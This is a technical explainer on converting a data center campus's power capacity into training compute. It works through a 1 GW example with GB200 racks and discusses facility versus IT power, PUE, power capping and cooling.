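# Converting a Data Center Campus's Power Capacity into Training FLOP

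## The calculation from gigawatts to training FLOP

A data center campus is a group of buildings on one site that share an electricity supply. Developers of large AI models now describe these sites by their power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a billion watts), and the biggest plans run to several gigawatts. The power supply limits how many AI chips can run on the site at once. That number, the speed of each chip and the length of a training run are enough to estimate how much arithmetic the campus could do to train a single AI model. The estimate takes one line of multiplication and division, and nearly all the difficulty is in determining the inputs.

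A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model data, mostly text, and adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. This requires additions and multiplications on decimal numbers, which computer scientists call floating-point operations, or FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent frontier model (one of the largest of its day) at around 1e26 FLOP, meaning a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, the job would take about 400 million years.

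Researchers measure training runs in FLOP partly because the total does not depend on how the developer spreads the work. Many chips running for a month can deliver the same count as fewer chips running for a year. Models also perform better as training compute rises, and this relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) prepared with Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. *Scaling Intelligence* reports that the training compute of the leading models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018.

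Training compute depends on power because every operation turns some electricity into heat, and a site has to deliver the electricity and remove the heat. According to EPRI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. In 2024, Epoch AI compared power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays as limits on the growth of training runs, and expected power to become the limit first. In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". TechRadar reported that the company was short of powered buildings ready to take them.

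Some analysts think the worry about power is overdone. A December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. This dispute is about how many gigawatts the industry can obtain, and a campus whose supply is already fixed can power only a limited number of chips either way.

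### The units

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. One GPU package counts as one accelerator here. Nvidia's "GB200 superchip" contains two GPUs, so a count of "GB200s" in a news report can mean either superchips or single GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its database of AI data centers, industry sources usually mean single GPUs.

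FLOP is the number of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. EPRI warns in its glossary that the common spelling "FLOPS" invites confusion between the two. The word "compute" is also ambiguous because people use it for both. An accelerator's peak performance is the highest FLOP/s on its data sheet for a stated number format. Accelerators run faster with formats that use fewer bits per number. The figures below use 8-bit numbers, as do most frontier training runs now, as far as Epoch AI knows.

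Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often express a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match its peak performance. One H100e is about 1.98e15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision.

A chip's power rating is its thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that its cooling must be able to remove. A chip can briefly draw more than its TDP, and EPRI treats the TDP as a proxy for the most power a chip can sustain under heavy load, such as training.

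Facility power is all the electrical power the campus can use, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the part that reaches servers, network switches, storage and management machines. A gigawatt of IT power supports noticeably more chips than a gigawatt of facility power, so the number of chips a campus can support depends on which of the two its stated capacity refers to.

### The formula

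An accelerator's TDP accounts for less than half of the power that the site must reserve for it. Three successive ratios cover the rest. Server overhead is the rated power of a whole server divided by the summed TDP of its accelerators, and it covers ordinary processors, memory and the links inside the server. IT overhead is total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers, and it adds storage, management machines and the switches between servers. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, and it adds cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and power supplies.

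Multiplying the TDP by all three ratios gives the all-in power per accelerator, and the full calculation is:

training FLOP = facility power ÷ (TDP × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE) × peak FLOP/s per accelerator × overall utilization × seconds × campus share

The first half of the calculation, up to the peak FLOP/s, matches the method Epoch AI uses for its database, which divides the power by the power per chip to get a chip count, then multiplies by the speed of one chip. The last three factors convert this peak rate into the total FLOP for one training run. Overall utilization is the useful arithmetic the run achieves as a fraction of the theoretical peak, averaged over calendar time, so it accounts for both the time chips spend waiting for data and the days lost to breakdowns. Campus share is the fraction of the campus's accelerators that the operator assigns to the run.

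The units cancel to leave FLOP. Dividing facility power, in watts, by the bracket, in watts per accelerator, gives the number of accelerators. Multiplying by FLOP/s per accelerator gives FLOP/s, and multiplying by seconds gives FLOP. The other factors are ratios, so they have no units.

The formula only multiplies and divides, so a small percentage error in any factor changes the answer by about the same percentage. If the true peak PUE is 10% higher than the assumed one, the campus can power about 9% fewer chips and the run gets about 9% fewer FLOP. Doubling the gigawatts doubles the result if the other factors stay the same, but they may change. For instance, a larger cluster can be harder to keep busy.

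### A worked example: 1 GW for 100 days

The reference case is a campus with 1 GW of facility power, filled with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack is liquid-cooled and links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. One 8-bit training run uses the whole campus for 100 days at 30% overall utilization.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, lists a TDP of 1,200 W per GPU in this rack. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* gives a speed of 360 petaFLOP/s (3.6e17 FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic for all 72 GPUs, or 5e15 FLOP/s each. The specification table in NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL72* lists 720 petaFLOP/s for the same rack. The larger number is for sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips a fixed share of values that software has set to zero. Training runs generally do not use this mode, so copying the larger number without halving it will double the final answer.

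Epoch AI calculated the three overheads for a data center at peak operation. The overheads for the server (1.53) and other IT equipment (1.14) come from Nvidia's designs, and the peak PUE (1.4) is the average of two published figures. The 30% is the low end of the 30–40% range that EPRI reports for most large runs.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per accelerator | 1,200 W × 1.53 | 1,836 W |
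| IT power per accelerator | 1,836 W × 1.14 | 2,093 W |
| All-in power per accelerator | 2,093 W × 1.4 | about 2,930 W |
| Accelerators on the campus | 1e9 W ÷ 2,930 W | about 341,000 |
| Peak rate of the campus | 341,000 × 5e15 FLOP/s | about 1.7e21 FLOP/s |
| Sustained rate | 1.7e21 FLOP/s × 0.30 | about 5.1e20 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | 5.1e20 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 s × 1 | about 4.4e27 FLOP |

The one-gigawatt campus comes to roughly 860,000 H100e. The accelerators use about 410 MW, the rest of the servers 217 MW, and other IT equipment 88 MW, which leaves 286 MW for cooling and losses. The IT total agrees with Nvidia's planning figure of 1.2 MW for a block of eight racks, or 2,083 W per GPU. This is not an independent check, because Epoch AI took its 1.14 multiplier for other IT equipment from the same reference design.

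The reference campus's 4.4e27 FLOP is about 200 times the 2.1e25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The campus could do GPT-4's training computation in half a day. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at approximately 5e26 FLOP and, as of September 2026, still lists it as the largest known training run. The campus would need 11 or 12 days to do the same amount of computation.

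Both comparison figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated the GPT-4 figure from the training hardware and the length of the run, using the second half of the formula above, and marks it as low-precision. For models whose developers disclose less, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, those inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Exact training compute is often proprietary, according to the background notes to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). There may therefore be larger runs than the largest one known.

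With the same racks and assumptions, a 5 GW campus would support about 2.2e28 FLOP and a 10 GW campus about 4.4e28. A campus in 2030 would presumably hold newer chips that do more arithmetic per watt, so these figures are not forecasts for that year.

### Compute, power demand and energy use

The worked example calculates how much compute a campus allows. People also use the formula to calculate the power a given run needs and the energy it uses. The three calculations share most of their inputs, but a value that is appropriate for one can make another inaccurate.

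The facility power that a run needs can be calculated from its FLOP and duration. On the reference hardware, a run of 1e28 FLOP requires about 2.3 GW if it has to finish in 100 days and half that if it can take 200. The calculation is shorter when the cluster is known. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its data on GPU clusters, multiplies TDP by the number of chips, a system overhead and PUE. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI did an equivalent calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 27 MW for 16,000 H100s at 1,700 W each, including all overheads.

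Forecasters tend to apply the same relation to growth rates. EPRI divides the yearly growth in training compute by the growth in run duration and in energy efficiency to get the growth in power demand. If compute grows 4 times a year, duration 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, power demand grows about 2.3 times. Epoch AI made its own projections of the three rates and concluded that the largest runs of 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 GW. That is the power developers would want if the trends continue, and Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it.

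More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a given training run and increase the FLOP that a given campus can supply. EPRI concedes that this weakens its own forecast, because if power limits developers, they may respond to an efficiency gain by training a larger model instead of using less power. Calculating FLOP from a fixed campus avoids this problem, since the power is already set and the efficiency gain only increases the FLOP.

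The energy a training run uses is its average power draw multiplied by its duration. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 starts from 246 million H100-hours and multiplies by 700 W per chip, by 2.03 for other computing hardware, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, which gives the energy use at peak power. Average draw during training is typically about three quarters of the peak, so Epoch AI also multiplies by about 0.75, for a total of 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The uncertainty is wide because the chip-hours rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. For the reference case, 1 GW for 100 days would be 2,400 GWh at constant full load, or about 1,800 GWh with the same 0.75 factor.

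The compute calculation should not include the factor of three quarters. Transformers, cables and cooling plant have to handle the chips' highest combined load, and a large training run keeps its chips working in step, so many of them reach high load at the same moment. If a planner sized the reference campus by average draw, it would hold about 455,000 accelerators instead of 341,000, and at full load they and their supporting equipment would draw 1.33 GW from a 1 GW supply. An operator could cap the power of each chip, but then the peak FLOP/s on the data sheet would no longer apply.

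The opposite mistake is to reduce the training FLOP because the campus draws less than its capacity on average. Chips draw less power when they wait for data or sit idle after a fault, and overall utilization already accounts for that lost computation. Also multiplying by 0.75 for the lower average draw would subtract part of the loss twice.

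## What a campus's stated gigawatts measure, and how much is drawn

In the reference case, 1 GW means facility power. Companies and journalists do not always specify which of at least six possible quantities their gigawatt figures refer to.

### Six quantities in the same unit

Contracted capacity, also called interconnection capacity, is the most power that a utility has agreed to deliver through the site's grid connection. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, a Microsoft study by Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), reports that these contracts usually fix a data center's power budget. A developer may sign for a full campus years before finishing it, so contracted capacity can be well above what the installed equipment can draw.

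On-site generation is the output of power plants on the property, often gas turbines. It can add to the grid supply or replace it until the connection is ready. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had grown to 200,000 GPUs by mid-2025, and EPRI expected it to draw 300 MW from the grid by that autumn, with gas generators supplying the shortfall until then. Adding the generators' capacity to that of the later grid connection would count some of the same load twice.

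Backup generators, usually diesel, start when the main supply fails. Developers often install enough to power the whole site at its peak, so their combined capacity is a useful clue to facility power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the peak, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

The other three are facility power, IT power and average draw. Epoch AI currently covers 96 AI data centers with a combined 19.6 GW of facility power and 15.1 GW of IT power. It estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance. If that range applies to the facility total, the 96 sites draw 12 to 16 GW on average.

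The formula uses the power available to servers and cooling at full load. This is the smaller of the supply the site can rely on and the load its transformers, switchgear and cooling plant can handle. For a training run that starts today, a campus with a 1 GW grid contract and 600 MW of finished buildings counts as 600 MW.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that large sites open in stages and that companies do not always explain the timetable. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater data center would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation in September 2027. On that schedule, the stated capacity would exceed the usable capacity for a year and a half.

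### One announcement, two chip counts

The estimated number of GPUs at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas depends on whether its stated capacity is facility power or IT power. EPRI describes the plan as 1.2 GW and 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. If the 1.2 GW is facility power, the reference case's 2,930 W per accelerator gives about 410,000 GPUs. If it is IT power, the figure per accelerator is 2,093 W and the site could hold about 573,000, or 40% more.

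The stated figure of 400,000 fits the interpretation that the campus's stated gigawatts measure facility power. Epoch AI's estimate that Abilene has 824 MW of IT power also fits, since that comes to about 1.15 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The match also suggests that the 400,000 are single GPUs, since 400,000 two-GPU superchips would need about 2.3 GW.

For a campus announced at 1 GW, the two readings give 341,000 and 478,000 accelerators, and 4.4e27 and 6.2e27 FLOP for the 100-day training run. The gap depends only on peak PUE, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers) and 1.4 for other operators. The misreading therefore inflates the chip count by 20% at a hyperscaler's site and by 40% elsewhere.

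Meta's engineers state a data center's capacity as IT power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a "150 MW datacenter" with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60. Meta has historically planned on 2.5 MW of IT power per switchboard, or 150 MW in total. But each switchboard can carry around 3 MW including cooling, so the site has about 180 MW of facility power. For this cluster, the planners also raised the IT budget to 2.7 MW per switchboard, or 162 MW in total. An account of the site could therefore give its capacity as 150, 162 or 180 MW.

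### Spare and stranded capacity

Operators keep some electrical equipment in reserve so that one failure does not shut down the servers. Suppose a site needs 400 MW and each of its transformers can carry 100 MW. The operator might install five transformers, one more than the load requires, which engineers call N+1. The nameplate ratings add up to 500 MW, but the operator can only plan on 400 MW. Under a stricter arrangement, 2N, the operator duplicates the whole supply path, and the nameplate ratings add up to twice the usable power. The total nameplate rating of an on-site gas plant also overstates the usable power, because some turbines will be out for maintenance at any given time.

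Racks also have spare power capacity. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that racks at Brookhaven National Laboratory each had a 70 kW supply and held five servers rated at 51 kW in total. The laboratory kept the remaining power, about 27% of each rack's supply, as redundancy.

Some capacity goes unused because network, storage and GPU racks draw different amounts of power and do not divide evenly among switchboards. At the Meta site, Ardestani and colleagues measured the gap between each switchboard's limit and the power planned for the racks below it. The gap averaged about 160 kW but was less than 50 kW at 13% of the switchboards. Moving GPU racks to even this out would have meant re-laying fiber, so Meta left them in place. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that the imbalance strands 5–10% of the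 site's power. On a 1 GW campus that would be 50–100 MW, enough for 17,000 to 34,000 of the reference accelerators. The reference case optimistically assumes that none of the gigawatt is stranded.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images

When owners don't disclose a site's power, outsiders can estimate it from the cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground beside the building, where satellite images show it as rows of rectangular units with fans.

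Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units, and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. They then apply a statistical model, fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. A formula then gives the IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

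The cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power. The cooling overhead accounts for this difference. Multiplying the IT power by peak PUE gives facility power.

The researchers checked the model's estimate of cooling capacity against a permit for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW using the industry's standard factors.

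Most sites cannot be checked this cleanly. According to the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A further analysis found that 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the reference campus, with 714 MW of IT power, that factor gives a range of 244,000 to 478,000 GPUs.

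Other documents can narrow this range. Diesel generators and gas turbines need air quality permits, and the applications often list the number and size of the machines. Companies also sometimes disclose how many chips they have. Epoch AI trusts IT power calculated from chip counts more than the cooling estimate, but chip counts are harder to get.

For Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, from sources that included direct reports and their own cooling and chip models. They chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. At the reference case's power per accelerator, 147 MW supports about 50,000 GPUs per building, while the ends of the range would support 47,000 and 65,000. The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the best documented AI sites in the world.

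The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated its capacity at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The method also fails on Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

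A satellite estimate yields IT power first, and dividing that by the IT power per accelerator gives a chip count. Converting to facility power and back is unnecessary, and it introduces an error if the two conversions use different values of peak PUE.

### Rated power and measured draw

Measurements suggest that servers stay well below their rated power, but chip counts based on ratings are calculated as if every server will at some point draw the full amount.

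Latif and colleagues tested a server with eight H100 GPUs that its manufacturer rates at 10.2 kW. It drew 1.86 kW when idle. While training the 13-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, it drew a median of 7.92 kW and a maximum of 8.42 kW. When they stress-tested the GPUs and CPUs at the same time to find the server's maximum draw, it peaked at 8.48 kW, 17% below the rating.

The same server drew less power when the software used its chips inefficiently. When training an image classifier, its median draw was 4.68 kW with batches of 512 images, compared with 6.26 kW with batches of 4,096. Training with the smaller batches also took five times as long and used four times as much energy, so the lower draw came from wasted chip time.

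Outsiders often estimate training energy by multiplying rated power by training hours, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025). For the eight-hour Llama run, this method would give 82 kWh, but the measured total was 62 kWh.

These measurements are a limited guide to how much power a large site must reserve, because they come from one air-cooled server and were taken a minute apart, so they could have missed spikes lasting less than a second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's GPUs can exceed their TDP for around 50 milliseconds while staying within it on average over a second.

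Patel and colleagues found a similar shortfall on an older server with eight A100 GPUs. The server is rated at 6.5 kW but never drew more than 5.7 kW in their tests. The GPUs often reached or exceeded their TDP during training, so the shortfall must have come from the fans, CPUs and other parts.

They also examined production clusters at a large cloud provider. Clusters that trained language models peaked at 97% of the power reserved for them, leaving almost no slack, while clusters that ran finished models for users (inference) peaked at 79%.

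The 97% seems hard to reconcile with servers that stay 12% below their rated power. The provider may have reserved less than the rated power, or the production jobs may have pushed the servers harder than the tests did. The published figures are normalized for confidentiality, so they don't show which explanation is correct. Either way, drawing 97% of reserved power does not imply drawing 97% of rated power, and the reference case uses only the rated figure.

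### Power swings in synchronized training

Inference clusters have a lower peak draw than training clusters because their servers are busy at different moments. In training, each GPU computes on its own share of the data, then all pause to exchange results, and none can begin the next cycle until the exchange finishes. Choukse and colleagues, from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report that a GPU's power draw can be near its TDP while it computes and near idle while it communicates.

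For an H100 this is a drop of about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If every GPU on the reference campus did the same at once, demand would fall by about 330 MW. Power swings less in whole clusters than in single chips. Patel and colleagues recorded changes of up to 37.5% of reserved power within two seconds in production training, compared with 9% in inference.

Power plants cannot follow changes this fast. NVIDIA says generators can take from 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings in demand are a further danger, because they can build up an oscillation if they match a natural frequency of the grid or its equipment. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings in one large job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, close to the natural frequencies of some turbine shafts and long transmission lines. In January 2019,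 a faulty power plant in Florida set off grid oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW. They caused no serious disruption, but the driving force from a large training job could be greater.

Training can destabilize the grid, which can affect how many gigawatts a developer gets. *EasyRider* reports that some new data center projects have been denied for this reason.

Operators can smooth the swings in power draw in three ways. They can run dummy calculations whenever the real work pauses. They can set a minimum draw in the GPU's power controller, a feature that Nvidia introduced with the GB200. Or they can equip the racks with batteries or capacitors that charge during the pauses and discharge during the computation.

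Dummy work slows training somewhat. Choukse and colleagues kept the slowdown under 5% with their software, and Ardestani and colleagues kept it under 3% at Meta, where the dummy load can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. The GPU's own control mainly increases energy use. In a simulation of a real training job, setting the floor at 90% of TDP raised energy use by 10.5%. This kind of smoothing raises the average draw but not the peak, so it does not change how many chips a campus can hold. In the formula, the slowdown lowers overall utilization.

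### Fitting more chips under the same supply

Oversubscription means installing servers whose combined ratings exceed the supply. Operators can do this because the electrical limit applies to the total power flowing through a switchboard, not to the servers' combined ratings. As the measurements above show, a server draws less than its rating even under heavy load. Components also don't all peak at the same time, and circuit breakers tolerate a brief overload. An operator who sizes the site by rated power will therefore leave some of the supply unused, and could install more servers without exceeding the limit.

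At Brookhaven, six servers at the measured maximum of 8.48 kW would draw 51 kW, the same as five at their rated power, so Latif and colleagues concluded that each rack could take a sixth server and keep its safety margin. In a simulation by Patel and colleagues, a control system let an inference cluster hold 30% more servers with minimal loss of performance.

Oversubscription may not suit training, because if all the chips peak together, an operator cannot count on some drawing less power while others draw more. Patel and colleagues argue that with only 3% headroom, an oversubscribed training cluster would have to keep slowing its servers or switch some off. *Lit Silicon* (2025) likewise finds much more room for oversubscription in inference than in training.

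The objection refutes only the part of the argument that relies on staggered peaks. A server that never exceeds 83% of its rating still leaves 17% unused, even when all the servers peak at once. The operator can also enforce a lower peak by power capping, or setting a limit below the chip's TDP. When the chip's draw reaches that limit, it lowers its clock frequency to keep the draw within it.

Capping a chip's power cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its performance, for two reasons. First, the power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to frequency, switching power falls with the cube of frequency, so a 5% cut in speed saves about 14% of that power. Second, some of the work does not depend on the chip's clock speed. Ardestani and colleagues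 found that a GB200's memory was as fast at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W, though it was 15% slower at 800 W. Time spent waiting for the network does not depend on clock speed either.

Meta simulated its training workloads at several power limits per GPU before it bought the chips. Lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W, a cut of 17%, reduced each GPU's performance by 5%. Lowering it to 900 W, a cut of 25%, reduced performance by 12%. Because the lower limits let more GPUs run on the same power supply, the cluster's total performance rose by 9% at 1,000 W and 6% at 900 W.

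The planners chose a limit of 960 W per GPU. In their table, the site could hold 86,000 GPUs at that limit or 74,000 at 1,200 W, and the lower limit gave about 11% more total throughput. The table's rack budgets imply closer to 76,000 GPUs at 1,200 W, which would reduce the gain to about 9%. Both gains are projections, since Meta never built the 1,200 W version. Network switch limits held the real cluster to 83,000 GPUs.

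After installation, measured draw was low enough to raise the limit to 1,020 W, which added about another 2%. Meta also wrote control software that averages the load on each switchboard over seven seconds. When the load nears 97% of the switchboard's limit, the software lowers the power cap on the GPUs it feeds. The software spreads the cut across those GPUs because one slow GPU in a synchronized job makes all the others wait.

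Suppose the operator of the reference campus makes the same trade, installing 15% more GPUs and capping each one's power so that the total still fits within 1 GW. Suppose also that each added GPU needs 893 W of IT power for everything other than the GPU itself, as in the reference case.

| | Without a cap | 15% more GPUs, with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs on the campus | 341,000 | 392,000 |
| IT power available per GPU | 2,093 W | 1,820 W |
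| Other IT equipment per GPU | 893 W | 893 W |
| Power limit of each GPU | 1,200 W | 927 W |
| Performance of each GPU, relative | 1.00 | about 0.90 |
| Training compute in 100 days | 4.4e27 FLOP | about 4.6e27 FLOP |

The performance figure is a linear interpolation between Meta's results at 900 W and 1,000 W. The operator pays for 15% more GPUs and gets 3–4% more training compute. A milder cap of 1,000 W would do better, leaving room for about 11% more GPUs and yielding about 5% more compute.

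Meta's gain was larger because it budgets only about 360 W of fixed power per GPU for the other equipment in the rack. Capping each GPU at 1,000 W therefore made room for about 15% more GPUs. Capping helps operators most when GPUs use most of the power.

The low allowance for other equipment was also a form of oversubscription. The planners assumed that network cards, switches and fans would not all reach their maximum together, and they cut the total by about another 10%. They reserved 49.2 kW for a rack that could draw 72.1 kW without those deductions. Partly for this reason, the finished site has only about 2,170 W of switchboard capacity per GPU, compared with 2,930 W in the reference case. At that density a 1 GW campus would hold about 460,000 GPUs, a third more than the reference case, although each would run below full speed. Some of the difference comes from Meta's smaller allowance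 for cooling, and the 180 MW used in this calculation leaves out any losses upstream of the switchboards. Even so, a count based on rated power looks low for an operator willing to manage power this closely.

Vendors' claims are more generous. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *What are operators using to identify and close the gap* advertised ten times more throughput per megawatt for its Blackwell platform than for the older Hopper on one class of models. This is a marketing claim about the output of models in use, and it does not mean that a megawatt powers more chips.

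*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim that energy storage in its GB300 racks cuts peak draw from the grid by about 30% without changing the power the GPUs receive. If peak draw were the only limit, the same supply could feed about 43% more racks. But storage only shifts energy from one moment to another, so it can't bring the peak below the average. A 30% cut is therefore possible only for a job whose average draw is at least 30% below its peak. The possible cut is smaller for a job that keeps its GPUs busy, because its average draw is closer to its peak.

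## Cooling and electrical losses

Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take 286 MW of the reference campus's 1 GW, and the rest goes to servers and network switches. The formula represents this overhead with one ratio, a peak PUE of 1.4. Choosing that ratio takes some care because most published PUE figures are annual averages and operators don't all count the same equipment as IT equipment.

### What PUE measures

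The international standard, ISO/IEC (2016), defines PUE as a ratio of two amounts of energy:

PUE = total data center energy ÷ IT equipment energy

Both amounts cover the same period, usually a year. A site that takes in 130 GWh over a year and delivers 100 GWh of it to IT equipment has a PUE of 1.3. The total includes the IT energy, so PUE cannot fall below 1.

The formula counts chips using peak PUE, which compares power capacities. Annual PUE compares energy use and is the right figure for an electricity bill. Either can be higher. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, so Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the average. But some overhead, such as lighting, stays the same when the servers are lightly loaded, which raises the annual PUE of a half-empty site. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, which publishes the company's PUE by campus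 and quarter, lists partial loading among the reasons new facilities start with a high PUE.

Partial PUE covers only part of a data center, such as one hall or its cooling system, and divides the energy used within that boundary by the IT energy used within it. A low partial PUE for a cooling system may therefore leave out transformers and backup batteries. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026) also covers designed PUE, which engineers predict before a site opens. It discourages direct comparison between data centers.

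PUE also depends on where operators meter IT energy. In the simplest category of measurement, according to RiT Tech's *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018*, they meter it at the output of the backup batteries. Energy lost between the batteries and the racks then counts as IT energy, which lowers the PUE. When Google's fleet average PUE was 1.10, the company's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* claimed that a looser but common reading of the rules would put its best site below 1.06.

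### From the substation to the rack

Electricity reaches a campus substation at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage there and again near the buildings, often to 415 or 480 V of alternating current (AC). The power then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), whose batteries carry the load in an outage until backup generators start. Many UPS units convert the AC to direct current (DC) and back again, losing some power each time. Switchboards, cables and busbars lose a little more on the way to the racks.

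IT power normally means the power entering the rack. Inside the rack, power supplies typically produce 54 V DC, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage further. Losses in both belong to server overhead, so counting them in PUE as well would subtract them twice.

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that 60–80% of non-IT electricity goes to cooling, 15–30% to electrical losses, and 5–20% to lighting and other uses. On the reference campus, that would be 172–229 MW for cooling, 43–86 MW for electrical losses, and 14–57 MW for the rest. The top of the last range is hard to believe for a gigawatt campus, since the power used by lights and offices should not grow in proportion to the number of chips.

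Small electrical losses compound from stage to stage, so five stages in series that are each 98% efficient deliver about 90% of the original power. NVIDIA claims that conventional systems can be less than 90% efficient from end to end, and proposes distributing power through the building as 800 V DC to remove several conversions.

Higher voltage also reduces the current that heats the cables. A 120 kW rack needs about 2,200 amps at 54 V but 150 at 800 V. For a given cable, heat loss rises with the square of the current, so designers can use much less copper and still lose less power.

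NVIDIA puts the total saving at up to 5% compared with today's 54 V systems. If the reference campus gained the full 5%, it could hold about 358,000 accelerators instead of 341,000. Part of that gain would come from conversions inside the rack, so that part would lower server overhead rather than PUE.

The gain also depends on how much of its power system a site converts to DC. Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture* describes options ranging from a single power rack that feeds its neighbors to equipment that converts medium-voltage AC directly to DC for a whole data hall. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a move from today's AC systems to hybrids and then to fully DC buildings, which NVIDIA is developing with Google and Microsoft. Campuses that open by 2030 could have any of these designs. The 5% is a vendor's upper figure for the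 change.

### Direct-to-chip liquid cooling

Almost every watt that enters a server leaves it as heat. In a conventional data center, fans blow air through the servers and into the hall, where cooling units transfer the heat to water. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each kilowatt requires an airflow of 165 to 170 cubic feet per minute. At that rate, a 120 kW rack would need about 9,500 liters of air per second. Water holds far more heat than the same volume of air, so about 3 liters per second would cool the same rack if the water warmed by 10 °C.

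In direct-to-chip cooling, a cold plate, which is a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on top of each chip. Pumps push coolant through the channels, where it absorbs the chip's heat. Nvidia's Rubin racks, the generation after Blackwell, use a coolant of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, controls and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, heat passes from the coolant through metal surfaces into a separate loop of water that serves the whole facility. The coolant then returns to the chips. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a CDU typically has more than 1 MW of capacity and handles multiple racks.

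The facility water carries the heat outdoors, where the operator can remove it in several ways. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans that can cool the water to a few degrees above the outdoor air temperature. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, which removes more heat and can cool the rest below the air temperature. A chiller is an industrial refrigerator that can supply cold water even in hot weather, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity.

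### Why chillers matter for the chip count

Chillers typically use the most electricity in a data center after the IT equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe an air-cooled chiller that draws 500 kW to remove 2 MW of heat when the outdoor air is 35 °C and the supply water is 20 °C. Chillers that pass their heat to a cooling tower are more efficient, removing about 7 W of heat per watt of electricity, though this varies with the weather.

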